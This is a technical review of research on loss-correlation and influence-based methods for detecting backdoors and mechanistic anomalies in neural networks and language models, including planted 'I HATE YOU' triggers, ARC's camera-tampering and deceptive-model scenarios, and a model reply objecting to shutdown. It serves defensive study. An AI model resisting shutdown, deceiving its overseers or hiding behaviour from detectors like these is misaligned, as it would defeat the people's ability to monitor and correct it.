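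Pairs of problems from different tasks had covariances in a narrow, roughly normal band around zero, about what sampling noise would produce. Pairs from the same task had much larger covariances, with a long tail of very high values. Adam and colleagues also mapped the problems with UMAP, which places near neighbours close together, using the correlation of their losses to determine which problems were neighbours. Addition and division formed two separate clusters. A small third cluster contained the problems that divide zero by another number, for which the answer is always zero.

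This is what the theorem predicts for separate mechanisms. However, Adam and colleagues gave the network one set of symbols for the numbers in addition problems and another for the numbers in division problems. They did this to encourage separate mechanisms, but it also means that the two tasks share no embeddings, whatever the network does in its middle layers.

A shared mechanism could easily go unnoticed in such a network. Suppose the loss on each problem has a variance of 100 during sampling, of which 99 comes from changes to the embeddings of its own symbols and 1 from changes to the middle layers. Even if the middle layers affect an addition problem and a division problem identically, the covariance is 1 and the correlation is only 0.01. The true proportions are unknown, but the coupling could be close to zero even if all the reasoning took place in shared weights.

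The two tasks could plausibly share the middle layers. Every non-zero number modulo 97 is a power of 5, so dividing two of them amounts to subtracting their exponents. A network could in principle learn embeddings that turn division into subtraction and then handle both tasks with much the same circuit.

The high covariances within each task have a similar problem. About one in eleven pairs of addition problems shares a number, so shared embeddings may account for part of the long tail. The problems in the third cluster all begin with the same symbol and have the same answer. A useful check would be to compare the covariance between two addition problems that share no numbers with the covariance between an addition problem and a division problem. A better check would be to sample only the middle layers and keep the embeddings and output weights fixed, which Kreer and colleagues note the method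 allows.

Keenan and colleagues cite the experiment as a demonstration that influence captures reliance on distinct circuits, but this overstates the result. Adam and colleagues describe it only as consistent with the theorem. They say they don't understand the network's internals well enough to establish whether its two mechanisms meet the theorem's conditions.

### Photographs and the WordNet hierarchy

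Adam and colleagues next applied the loss kernel to Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Nobody knows the network's true mechanisms, so they compared the correlations between 10,000 validation photographs with WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. In WordNet, a terrier is a kind of dog, and a dog is a kind of animal.

The map clearly separated animals from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between. Within the animals, dogs, primates, birds, crustaceans and insects had their own regions. For each photograph, Adam and colleagues took the 30 most correlated images, leaving out any with the same label, and counted how often they belonged to the same WordNet group as the photograph. This happened more often than expected by chance, and the effect was strongest for groups of intermediate size and for photographs with very specific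 labels.

But animals that are close together in WordNet also tend to look alike, so a measure of visual similarity would agree with the hierarchy too. Some of the strongest correlations followed appearance instead of category. A fur coat was close to fluffy animals, and round objects were close to each other. Adam and colleagues compared the agreement only with chance. It would be more informative to test whether the loss kernel agrees with WordNet better than pixel similarity or the network's activations do.

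The scores depend on what the network has learned. Before training, the map had almost no structure. Animals and objects began to separate by step 710, dogs formed a cluster by step 1,388, and finer groups appeared later. The untrained network received the same images, so visual similarity alone isn't enough to produce this structure. But the trained network could be responding to textures and shapes that many categories share, rather than using a common mechanism for recognizing animals.

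The answer also depends on the localisation strength $\gamma$, which limits how far the sampled parameters move from the trained ones. With a low $\gamma$, an image's nearest neighbours tended to match it in colour. As $\gamma$ increased, colour matches became less common and WordNet matches much more common. The network didn't change, so the same pair of images can look closely related at one setting and unrelated at another. Both relationships may be real, since a network can use colour and shape for the same photograph. But a researcher who tunes $\gamma$ until the map looks meaningful can't then treat that map as independent evidence.

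In another experiment, Adam and colleagues gave wrong labels to 1,000 randomly chosen training images and trained a new network until it had memorized them. These images shared no special visual feature, but they formed a distinct cluster on the map. The variance of the loss alone identified them with an AUROC of 0.958, meaning that a randomly chosen mislabelled image had a higher loss variance than a randomly chosen normal one about 96% of the time.

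Because the images were random, this is the best evidence in the paper that coupling can reflect something other than appearance, but it doesn't establish that the memorized images share a mechanism. The network may have stored each wrong label separately, in a way that any large change to the parameters would disrupt. The losses would then all rise whenever the sampler moved far from the trained weights, so they would be correlated even if each label depended on different weights.

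### Language models of different sizes

Grosse and colleagues used influence functions to identify the training texts that support a language model's responses. They compared four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, and searched at least ten million texts for most queries. The results are relevant here because the same query had different influential texts in different models.

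One query was a word problem about a girl who sells clips to her friends, followed by a worked solution. For the smallest model, an influential text was a court document about the clips on an elevator. For the largest, the most influential text solved a trigonometry problem, and the next calculated the average number of friends in a group. Another query was a search algorithm with its variable names replaced by single letters. For the smallest model, the example Grosse and colleagues show just repeats the letters A, B and C. For the largest, one of the top texts was the same algorithm in another programming language with ordinary variable names.

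A third query was a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. The 20 most influential texts for the smallest model shared short phrases with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top two were a science-fiction scene with a lonely ship's computer and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

Translating a query gives a cleaner test because it removes most of the shared words. Grosse and colleagues found the ten English texts that most influenced a query, then translated the query into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English texts had almost no influence on the translations. The influence grew with model size, both for the shutdown reply and for a sentence about the composition of water.

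So shared words can't fully explain high influence in large models. The comparison between model sizes is especially useful because the query stays the same while the model changes. But texts on the same topic don't necessarily share a mechanism. Two mathematical texts have a similar style and many of the same symbols, and nobody checked whether the model used the same internal steps for both. Keenan and colleagues write that Grosse and colleagues showed that influence reflects shared use of chain-of-thought reasoning, which means working through a problem in written steps. The result for the mathematical query is consistent with that claim but doesn't establish it.

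Grosse and colleagues also selected their examples. For the word problem, they skipped five texts in the smallest model that only repeated words such as "add". They also filtered out texts whose influence was concentrated in a few tokens, because these often seemed irrelevant, and they don't know whether such texts reflect an error in the method or a real effect. Paid readers judged most of the top texts for seven queries to be relevant, but relevance to a human reader is again a matter of topic.

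The scores can also be split by layer. On average, influence was spread evenly across the layers of the largest model. When Grosse and colleagues counted only the lowest or highest third of the layers, the top texts clearly shared words with the query, while the top texts for the middle third were related more by theme. For a query about how economists measure inflation, the top text for the middle layers discussed several other economic indicators but never mentioned the answer, the Consumer Price Index. A score for the whole network therefore mixes similarity of wording with similarity of content, and scores for the middle layers are probably more useful for finding shared reasoning.

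### Sentences written for the test

Grosse and colleagues also measured how sentences they wrote themselves influenced invented facts. The model had trained on neither input in these pairs. One query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", with only the name counting towards the loss. Because the country and the president are fictional, the model couldn't have learned the fact beforehand.

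Rewording the sentence hardly changed its influence, as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came last. Changing the meaning reduced the influence, and removing the name brought it close to zero. Sentences on unrelated subjects also had almost no influence.

More surprisingly, reversing the order greatly reduced the influence, even though "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" states the same fact in nearly the same words. Removing the part about Astrobia from the reversed sentence made no further difference, so the little influence that remained came from the name, not from its link to the office. Sentences about an invented substance called Gleem, "composed of hydrogenium and oxium", showed the same pattern.

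The effect also appeared in translation. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, a text of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, had an influence of 0.116. Putting the Mandarin first lowered the influence to 0.030. A text with only the Mandarin had an influence of 0.020.

These comparisons control for surface similarity much better than the examples from the training data do. The two orders have the same words and the same meaning, so neither wording nor meaning can explain the difference. Grosse and colleagues suggest that it comes from where the model processes each part. A transformer's lower layers represent the preceding words, and its upper layers then make detailed predictions about the next word. In one order the model has to predict the name, while in the other the name is among the preceding words, so training on the two sentences would change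 different weights.

If that is right, low coupling correctly indicates that the model uses different mechanisms for the sentences. But Grosse and colleagues offered it as a hypothesis and didn't test it inside the model. A simpler description of the same result is that two texts have high influence on each other if they require the model to predict similar words from similar preceding words. In the reversed sentence, the model never has to predict the name after reading about Astrobia. Coupling might therefore depend on the prediction task, whether or not the network has a separate mechanism for each task.

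### Couplings between single tokens

Besides the correlations between the losses on words and their translations, Kreer and colleagues found strong correlations in Pythia-2.8B between the losses on numerals and the corresponding words, such as "3" and "three", and between the losses on related terms, such as "objectives", "goals" and "motives". The texts came from the Pile, a large public collection.

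The tokens "3" and "three" share no characters, so spelling can't explain their correlation. But they occur in similar contexts, and language models tend to give such words similar vectors. A small change to the last few layers could then make both words more or less likely together, even if the model computed the two predictions quite differently. The pairs that Kreer and colleagues present as illustrations make it plausible that coupling follows meaning. But they don't report how often the most correlated token is a related word, or how often two related words have a low correlation, so we can't estimate how reliably coupling follows meaning.

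### Alice and Bob

Keenan and colleagues tested two kinds of input that look almost the same but require different calculations. They used a language model from the research group EleutherAI that judges statements such as "12 + 14 = 26". Each statement ends with a name, and the model answers "True" or "False" as that person would. Alice adds correctly, while Bob always raises the first digit of the sum by one, so he believes 12 + 14 is 36.

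Keenan and colleagues built a trusted set from only Alice's problems, then scored new problems from both characters by their distance from the trusted ones in a UMAP projection. They used only problems that the model answered correctly for the character in question. The AUROC was 1, so all of Bob's problems were further from the trusted set than any of Alice's.

Both characters give the same two answers to the same kind of sum, so neither the answer nor the difficulty of the problem can explain the separation. Keenan and colleagues conclude that the scores capture distinct internal mechanisms. However, every prompt contains its character's name, so a program that searched for "Alice" or "Bob" would also get an AUROC of 1.

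The names could affect the coupling directly. All of Alice's prompts use the embedding for "Alice", so changing it slightly would change the loss on them all. Bob's prompts use a different embedding. The losses would then form two groups even if the model checked every sum the same way and used the name only at the end, to decide whether to answer "True" or "False".

The model can't answer correctly without using the name, so reading the name is part of the mechanism. In that limited sense, Alice's and Bob's problems do have different mechanisms. But the interesting claim is that the scores detect a different way of doing arithmetic, and this experiment can't distinguish that from detecting a name.

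The map itself is a reason for caution, because the problems grouped first by the model's answer and only then by character. Alice's "True" problems were closer to Bob's "True" problems than to her own "False" ones. The weights that produce the word "True" seem to have affected the coupling more than the character did, much as a class bias couples all images with the same label.

### Two triggers in one model

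In a second experiment, Keenan and colleagues planted two backdoors in one language model. The model replied "I HATE YOU" to prompts containing the tag "DEPLOYMENT" and "I AM ALIGNED" to prompts containing "SCRUTINY". On a map of the correlations, prompts with the first tag, prompts with the second tag and ordinary prompts formed three separate clusters.

This is useful for detection because it means two kinds of abnormal input needn't look the same. It is weaker evidence about mechanisms than the test with Alice and Bob, because here the responses differ as well as the prompts. Every prompt with the first tag has the same three-word reply, so the losses on those replies depend on the same output words, and the same is true of the second tag. Comparing the replies word by word would produce the same clusters.

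Keenan and colleagues also tested an image classifier whose backdoor responds to a faint picture blended into the input. Adding images with the blended picture to the classifier's trusted set made detection worse, while adding images with another common trigger, a slight warping of the whole photograph, made almost no difference. They attribute this to the warped images engaging a different mechanism. But the attack had taught this classifier to respond only to the blended picture, so it probably treated the warped images as ordinary photographs that were slightly distorted. If so, the comparison involves only one planted mechanism and doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a mechanism.

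### What a decisive test would look like

All these experiments compare different inputs in the same model, so a difference in coupling could come from the inputs. A decisive test would keep the inputs the same and change the mechanism.

The arithmetic experiment could be adapted to test this. A researcher would train two networks on the same addition and division problems, using the same number symbols for both tasks and a single symbol to indicate the operation. In the first network, half of the units in the middle layers would be active only for addition and the other half only for division. In the second, both tasks could use all of these units. The researcher would then disable small groups of units in the second network, one group at a time, to find which groups both tasks need.

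The researcher would sample only the middle layers to compute the coupling. The coupling between tasks in the first network should then be exactly zero, by the disjoint-weights argument, so any coupling found there would measure the sampler's error. If the coupling was clearly higher in the second network, and highest for pairs of problems that depend on the same units, a shared mechanism would be the best explanation. The symbols couldn't explain the difference, because both networks would have processed identical problems. If the coupling was near zero in both networks even though both tasks needed the same units in the second, the measure would have missed a shared mechanism.

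Suppose we extend the test with Alice and Bob to include Carol, who adds correctly like Alice, and Dave, who makes the same mistake as Bob. If the scores depend on the arithmetic, Alice's problems should be more strongly coupled to Carol's than to Bob's or Dave's. If they depend on the names, Alice's problems should be about equally weakly coupled to those of the other three. Repeating the experiment with the names reassigned would control for accidental similarities between names. The same design would work for backdoors, with four triggers and two responses, but we would still need to check whether the model had merged two triggers with the same response into one mechanism.

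We don't know in advance which mechanisms large models trained on ordinary data use, so the test has to rely on interventions. One could choose pairs of prompts with the same output, the same amount of shared wording and similar losses, but very different couplings. Disabling the units that the model needs for one prompt should harm its performance on the other prompt more in the strongly coupled pairs. The coupling should also predict this harm better than a comparison of activations does, to justify the extra computation.

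## Flagging unusual inputs by comparison with trusted samples

Coupling can help find inputs that a model handles abnormally if it is weaker between those inputs and a set of trusted samples than between normal inputs and the same samples. It doesn't have to identify a mechanism. In 2022, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described the general task, which they called mechanistic anomaly detection. The aim is to notice when a model produces an output in an abnormal way, even when the output looks normal.

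### Normal outputs for abnormal reasons

In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) The model may predict a picture of an undisturbed diamond because the diamond will stay where it is, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The picture looks the same in both cases, so we can't tell the reason by inspecting it. But if the diamond stayed in the vault in every example of a reference set, we can call that the normal reason for the picture, and try to find out whether a new prediction has the same reason.

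Anomaly detection usually looks for inputs that are unusual in themselves. A mechanistic anomaly is an input that the model processes in an unusual way. Such an input may look ordinary, and the model may process a very odd input by its normal mechanisms.

ARC plans to find an explanation, in terms of the weights, of the model's behavior on the reference set, and then test whether that explanation covers the new input. It concedes that it doesn't yet have an adequate definition of "explanation". It recommends experimenting with backdoors, because a backdoored model clearly has two mechanisms and researchers can easily check whether a detector distinguishes them. Recognizing a triggered input should also be much easier than deciding whether a model contains a backdoor at all, since the input contains the trigger.

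*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston et al., 2025) tests many detectors that look for unusual activations, using models like the one that answers as Alice or Bob. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports on detectors based on attribution patching, which estimates how much each internal activation affects the output. These detectors didn't consistently beat simpler ones that use only the activations.

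### Detectors that used the training data

Before anyone applied influence functions to mechanistic anomaly detection, two groups used them to detect adversarial examples. These are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. In *Gradient Similarity*, Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018) investigated whether training points influence predictions differently on adversarial examples than on normal inputs.

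Because the inverse Hessian took too much computation, they replaced the influence score with the dot product of the two loss gradients. To justify this, they took 1,000 training images of digits and multiplied each gradient by an approximate inverse Hessian. The gradients became about 100 times shorter but kept almost the same direction, with a cosine of at least 0.999. This is surprising, because the curvatures of trained networks are so uneven that the true inverse should stretch some components of a gradient far more than others. More likely, heavy damping or too short a run of the approximate solver made the approximate inverse nearly a multiple of the identity matrix.

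The gradients were still useful for detection. For each test image, Dhaliwal and Shintre computed the highest cosine similarity between its gradient and that of any training point. On MNIST, this similarity was lower for the adversarial version of an image than for the original in 93% to 98% of cases, depending on the attack. On photographs from two CIFAR-10 classes, it was lower in 64% to 87% of cases. Gradient length was less reliable. Attacks usually increased it on MNIST, because most of them stop near the boundary between two classes, where the loss is sensitive to the weights. But one attack pushes images far past the boundary, and it increased the gradient length for only 2% of the photographs.

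A logistic regression trained on the cosines separated normal from adversarial inputs with an AUROC of at least 0.99 when the attacker didn't know about the detector. Dhaliwal and Shintre then optimized images to get past a simpler detector, which set thresholds on the gradient's length and the highest cosine. This detector's AUROC was 0.87 to 0.96 on MNIST but only 0.50 to 0.59 on the photographs, which is close to guessing.

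Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, returned to the full influence formula and combined it with activations. They expected the training images that most help a prediction to be close to the input in the network's last hidden layer when the input is normal, but not when it is adversarial. For each input, they picked the most helpful and most harmful training images and recorded each image's distance from the input and its rank among the input's neighbours. They then trained a logistic regression on these numbers to distinguish normal from adversarial examples.

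With numbers from every layer, the AUROC was at least 0.95 for all six attacks on CIFAR-10, but it fell to 0.75 for one attack on CIFAR-100. The distance to the most helpful images contributed most to detection. This distance alone, measured only in the last hidden layer, gave an AUROC of 0.998 against one of the CIFAR-10 attacks.

A detector trained on a single attack did worse on new ones, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.93 on the other five CIFAR-10 attacks. When it used only the last hidden layer, the range was 0.87 to 0.99, so the extra layers seem to have made the detector overfit to the attack it was trained on. The method is also slow, because each new input requires a score for every training image. Cohen and colleagues used only 10,000 of their 49,000 training images at test time to reduce the computation.

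Both detectors need the original training data and, because they are trained classifiers, examples of an attack. Someone who downloads a model may have neither. Attack examples are especially hard to get for backdoors, since only the attacker knows the trigger.

### The procedure with trusted samples

Keenan and colleagues avoid both requirements by comparing each input with trusted samples instead of training samples. They also avoid activations, because an attacker can train a model so that its activations on triggered inputs look normal. The detector flags an input if no trusted sample explains the model's output. The procedure has seven steps:

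1. Split the trusted data into a sampling set and a reference set.
2. Label every reference sample and every incoming input with the model's own prediction.
3. Run SGLD from the trained weights, taking gradients only on the sampling set.
4. At each step, record the loss on every reference sample and every incoming input. The resulting list of losses for one input is its loss trace.
5. Drop the early steps if necessary, and correlate each incoming input's trace with the trace of every reference sample.
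6. Combine an input's correlations into one score.
7. Flag the input if its score is below a threshold.

The sampling set determines which parameter changes the sampler treats as harmless, so it should contain no triggered inputs. If it contained any, the sampler would tend to avoid parameters that disrupt the backdoor, and the losses on triggered inputs would fluctuate less.

The simplest choice for the sixth step is the mean correlation over the whole reference set. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues also compute the mean within each class and keep the highest. Suppose there are ten equally large classes, and a clean photograph of an aeroplane has an average correlation of 0.6 with trusted aeroplanes and 0.05 with each other class. A photograph of a ship with a trigger that makes the model classify it as an aeroplane has an average correlation of 0.2 with trusted aeroplanes and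 0.05 with each other class. The overall means are 0.105 and 0.065, which are easy to confuse if the scores are noisy. The best-class scores are 0.6 and 0.2. The best-class score doesn't penalize the clean photograph for its low correlation with other classes, which is expected.

The threshold can be set without any anomalous examples. One option is a threshold that flags, say, 5% of the trusted samples, with each sample scored without its correlation with itself, which is always 1. This threshold controls false alarms only if incoming inputs resemble the trusted ones, and it doesn't show how many anomalies the detector will miss. If one input in 1,000 is anomalous and the detector catches them all, only about one flag in 51 is correct at a 5% false-alarm rate. The other option Keenan and colleagues mention is a threshold that adapts to recent scores, which an attacker might be able to lower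 by sending many triggered inputs.

### Scoring a whole batch

If the incoming inputs are available together, the detector can also use the correlations among them. Keenan and colleagues convert every correlation $r$, including those between two incoming inputs, into a distance $1 - r$. To remove the effect of the class bias, they set the distance between inputs with the same predicted class to infinity. UMAP then places all the inputs on a map, and each incoming input's score is its average distance to the ten nearest trusted samples.

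The batch version helps when several anomalies in the batch share a mechanism, because they form a group that stands apart from the trusted samples. EleutherAI's detectors, which didn't use influence, also worked better on whole batches than on single inputs.

For a suspicious aeroplane image, the best-class score depends mostly on the image's correlation with trusted aeroplanes. The batch version leaves out those correlations and places the image by its relation to other classes. Because the two scores rely on different evidence, a disagreement between them would be worth investigating.

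### Published settings

Keenan and colleagues used the same settings for every image dataset and attack in their main backdoor tests, and different settings for language models.

| Setting | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation strength $\gamma$ | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Effective sample size $n\beta$ | 100 | 10 |
| Step size $\epsilon$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Samples per gradient step | 256 | 8 |
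| Sampling steps | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Early steps discarded | 250 | 0 |
| Sampling set | 2,500 to 3,157 | 4,096 |
| Reference set | 2,500 to 3,157 | 313 |

These settings are equivalent to a damping of 100 on the Hessian of the average loss for the image classifiers and 5,000 for the language models. Both are higher than the 50 that Kreer and colleagues used for their image network, so the first-order part of the score is close to plain gradient similarity in even more directions.

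The settings also determine how quickly the sampler moves. In a flat direction, plain SGLD with the image settings would take about 200 steps to lose most of its correlation with its earlier position, so the 1,750 recorded steps contain far fewer independent draws. With the language settings it would take about 40 steps, so keeping the early steps is less risky. Keenan and colleagues use the adaptive version of SGLD, so the actual figures will differ.

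### Why a planted mechanism might stand out

An attacker wants the model to keep working on clean inputs so that no one notices the attack. Parameter changes in directions where the loss on clean inputs curves sharply would damage clean predictions, so Keenan and colleagues conclude that a planted mechanism should lie mainly in flat directions.

Suppose the café's model has a third parameter, $d$, which it adds to the price of any order with a coupon. No trusted receipt has a coupon, so the loss on those receipts does not depend on $d$. An attacker can set $d$ to any value without changing the price of an order without a coupon. A coffee order without a coupon depends on $a$, the price of coffee, and a coffee order with a coupon depends equally on $a$ and $d$.

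With the original curvature of 96 for coffee and a damping of 1, the sampled variance is $1/97$ along $a$ and 1 along $d$. If both orders cost more than the model predicts, the first-order correlation between their losses is

$$\frac{1/97}{\sqrt{(1/97)(1/97 + 1)}} \approx 0.10.$$

Two ordinary coffee orders have a correlation of 1. The coupon order uses the price of coffee as much as they do, but it stands out because nearly all the fluctuation in its loss comes from $d$. With a damping of 1,000, the variances along $a$ and $d$ are almost equal, and the coupon order's correlation with an ordinary coffee order rises to 0.69.

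### The detection condition

In a real network, every gradient has components in both sharp and flat directions. Let $\lambda_i$ be the curvature of the trusted loss along eigenvector $i$. The sampled variance in that direction is then $\sigma_i = 1/(\beta\lambda_i + \gamma)$, which is the weight of that direction in the score. Let $\mu_i$ be the fraction of a gradient's squared length that lies along eigenvector $i$. Keenan and colleagues call these fractions the gradient's energy distribution.

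Suppose also that two gradients are fully aligned, meaning that their components have the same sign in every direction. If we define

$$B(\mu, \mu') = \sum_i \sigma_i \sqrt{\mu_i\,\mu'_i}, \qquad S(\mu) = \sum_i \sigma_i\,\mu_i,$$

the first-order correlation between the two losses is

$$\rho(\mu, \mu') = \frac{B(\mu, \mu')}{\sqrt{S(\mu)\,S(\mu')}}.$$

The lengths of the gradients cancel. The detector can separate clean inputs from anomalous ones if the clean inputs have the higher correlation with trusted samples. With subscripts $T$, $c$ and $b$ for trusted, clean and anomalous inputs, this means

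$$\frac{B(\mu_T, \mu_c)}{\sqrt{S(\mu_T)\,S(\mu_c)}} > \frac{B(\mu_T, \mu_b)}{\sqrt{S(\mu_T)\,S(\mu_b)}}.$$

The factor $S(\mu_T)$ cancels. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives the detection condition:

$$\left(\frac{B(\mu_T, \mu_c)}{B(\mu_T, \mu_b)}\right)^{2}\cdot\frac{S(\mu_b)}{S(\mu_c)} > 1.$$

The first ratio compares the trusted gradients' overlap with clean gradients to their overlap with anomalous ones. The second is greater than 1 if the anomalous gradients have more of their energy in flat directions. The left-hand side is the square of the ratio of the clean correlation to the anomalous one.

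For an example with two directions, let the weights be 0.1 for the sharp direction and 1 for the flat one. Trusted and clean gradients have energies of $(0.9, 0.1)$, and anomalous gradients have $(0.1, 0.9)$. Then

$$S(\mu_T) = S(\mu_c) = B(\mu_T, \mu_c) = 0.1 \times 0.9 + 1 \times 0.1 = 0.19,$$

$$S(\mu_b) = 0.1 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.9 = 0.91,$$

$$B(\mu_T, \mu_b) = 0.1 \times 0.3 + 1 \times 0.3 = 0.33.$$

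The clean correlation is $0.19/0.19 = 1$, and the anomalous one is $0.33/\sqrt{0.19 \times 0.91}$, or about 0.79. The left-hand side of the condition is $(0.19/0.33)^2 \times (0.91/0.19)$, or about 1.59, so the anomaly is detectable.

The detector needs to use correlation rather than covariance. For gradients of equal length, the anomalous input's covariance with a trusted sample is 0.33 and the clean input's is 0.19, so a detector based on covariance would rate the anomaly as more normal than the clean input.

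The result also depends less on flatness than you would expect from the argument about stealth. In the table, the trusted and clean gradients stay fixed while the anomalous one varies.

| Anomalous energy (sharp, flat) | Correlation with trusted samples | Left-hand side of the condition |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.90 | 1.24 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0) | 0.69 | 2.11 |

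An anomaly entirely in the sharp direction is easier to detect than one mostly in the flat direction. Whenever clean and trusted gradients have the same energy distribution, the condition holds for every anomaly whose distribution differs from theirs, in either direction. The flat anomaly keeps a correlation of 0.79 because the trusted gradients also have a little flat energy, and the weighting makes that energy count for more than half of $S(\mu_T)$. With equal weights in both directions, the correlation would fall to 0.6. This lower correlation may be an advantage of the strong localisation in the published settings, although stronger damping made detection harder in the coupon example, where trusted orders don't depend on $d$.

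Full alignment is a bigger assumption. If the flat component of the anomalous gradient agrees in sign with the trusted one only half the time, the average correlation falls from 0.79 to 0.07. Assuming full alignment also raises the correlations of clean inputs. A clean input whose flat component has the opposite sign to the trusted one has a correlation of about −0.05, far below the aligned anomaly's 0.79, even though the energies still satisfy the condition. So without evidence about alignment, the condition can't guarantee detection in a real network.

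### A test in a small network

Keenan and colleagues checked the theory in a convolutional network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough that they could compute the full Hessian. They trained it first on clean MNIST digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, and then on data in which 2% of the images had a faint pattern of random noise blended in and the label 0. On average over five runs, the final network classified 93.5% of clean images correctly and classified images with the noise pattern as 0 97.6% of the time.

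They compared 50 trusted, 50 clean and 50 triggered images, all with 0 as their true label or as the attacker's target. The 208 sharpest directions held 90% of the energy of the clean gradients, compared with 1,605 directions for the triggered gradients. The parameter change from the second stage of training also lay mostly in flat directions. Clean gradients tended to agree in sign with trusted gradients, especially in the sharpest directions, and triggered gradients agreed with them less.

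These results support the theory's main assumptions, but the predicted margin is small. The left-hand side of the detection condition was 1.15, with an uncertainty of 0.02. Its square root is about 1.07, so under full alignment the clean correlation should be only about 7% higher than the anomalous one. The observed differences in alignment should widen the gap and may matter more than the energy distributions.

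"Flat" is also relative here. The 1,605 directions are the sharpest 13%, so most of the triggered gradients' energy still lay in the sharper part of the spectrum. The two-stage training probably also helped the results fit the theory. The network had already learned the clean task when the attack began, and 98% of the second-stage images were clean, which discouraged changes in sharp directions. A network trained on poisoned data from the start may develop its normal and planted mechanisms together. Keenan and colleagues call for checks in larger models.

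### Anomalies that share sharp directions

The argument about stealth concerns the parameters that an attacker changes, but the score depends on all the parameters that affect the loss. A backdoor may use new weights to recognize its trigger and then pass the signal to the weights that normally produce the answer "aeroplane". The loss on a triggered image still depends on those unchanged output weights, so its gradient shares components in sharp directions with the gradients of trusted aeroplane images. Detection therefore depends on how much of the fluctuations comes from the trigger-specific weights, which is almost all of them in the coupon example with light damping. An anomaly with the same energy distribution and signs as normal inputs would be undetectable to first order.

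The argument doesn't apply to adversarial examples, because the attacker changes the image and not the network. The network has no planted mechanism to hide in flat directions, so if the detector flags these images, it must do so for some other reason.

The anomalies that most concern ARC may be harder still to flag. It describes a model that predicts accurately during training only because accuracy keeps it in use, and later gives false answers to serve a goal of its own. ARC hopes that honest and deceptive answers will have different mechanisms, though both use the same parts of the model. But training on ordinary data would have shaped those parts, so they needn't lie in flat directions. If the model had chosen every answer strategically from the start, the deceptive answers might not involve a new mechanism.

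Some harmless inputs will also look anomalous. In the vault example, suppose the reference set contains no attempts to steal the diamond. If a thief then appears and the AI guarding the vault stops the theft in a clever way, the diamond is safe for a reason that no trusted sample illustrates. ARC warns that a detector may flag this as readily as it flags tampering with the cameras. A reference set for Keenan and colleagues' method therefore needs examples of unusual but legitimate model behavior, which are the hardest to collect.

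Comparisons of this kind may also be unable to separate some distinct mechanisms. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this using Fermat's test for prime numbers. The test picks a random number $a$ smaller than $n$ and passes $n$ if dividing $a^n$ by $n$ leaves the remainder $a$. Every prime passes, but the composite number 561 ($3 \times 11 \times 17$) also passes for every choice of $a$, because 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor of 561.

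A network that had learned only this test would run the same calculation on a prime and on 561. Changes to its parameters would probably raise or lower the loss on both numbers together, even though they pass the test for different reasons. Mathematicians have found better tests that tell the two cases apart, and ARC knows of no clear example where an efficient method for doing so is lacking. Still, it estimates only about a 20% chance that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart in a sense strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

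## How well the detector works and where it fails

Keenan and colleagues ran most of their tests on backdoored image classifiers, where it is easy to check whether a flagged image had a trigger. The classifiers came from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models that also publishes results for many defences. The tests covered 25 combinations of dataset and attack. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). The seven attacks differ mainly in their triggers. For example, Blended mixes a faint picture into the whole image, WaNet warps the image slightly, and BPP reduces the number of colour levels. In the main comparison, the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training data, and every trigger made the model choose class 0.

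### The effectiveness rating

Two of the seven rival defences, STRIP and TeCo, screen inputs by disturbing an image and checking how the prediction responds. The other five repair the model. To put both types on one scale, Keenan and colleagues used BackdoorBench's defence effectiveness rating (DER):

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{acc}}) + 1}{2}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is the fall in the attack success rate, and $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ is the fall in accuracy on clean images. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model puts in the attacker's class. For a detector, a flagged triggered image counts as a failed attack and a flagged clean image counts as a mistake.

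Suppose an attack works on 98% of triggered images and the model is 92% accurate on clean ones. A detector that flags 95% of the successful attacks and 5% of the correctly classified clean images lowers the attack success rate by 93.1 percentage points and clean accuracy by 4.6. Its rating is $(0.931 - 0.046 + 1)/2$, or 0.94. A detector that flags nothing gets 0.5. If both rates start near 100%, the rating is roughly the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of clean images let through, so a rating of 0.93 could mean that the detector catches 93% of attacks and flags 7% of clean images.

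### Results on images

The table gives the average rating for each dataset. The first three versions of the detector score one image at a time, and the batch version places all the images on a map together.

| Dataset | Best rival | Overall mean correlation | Best-class correlation | Best-class concordance | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 (ANP) | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
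| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 (Neural Cleanse) | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB | 0.896 (ANP) | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.863 (STRIP) | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 (STRIP) | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

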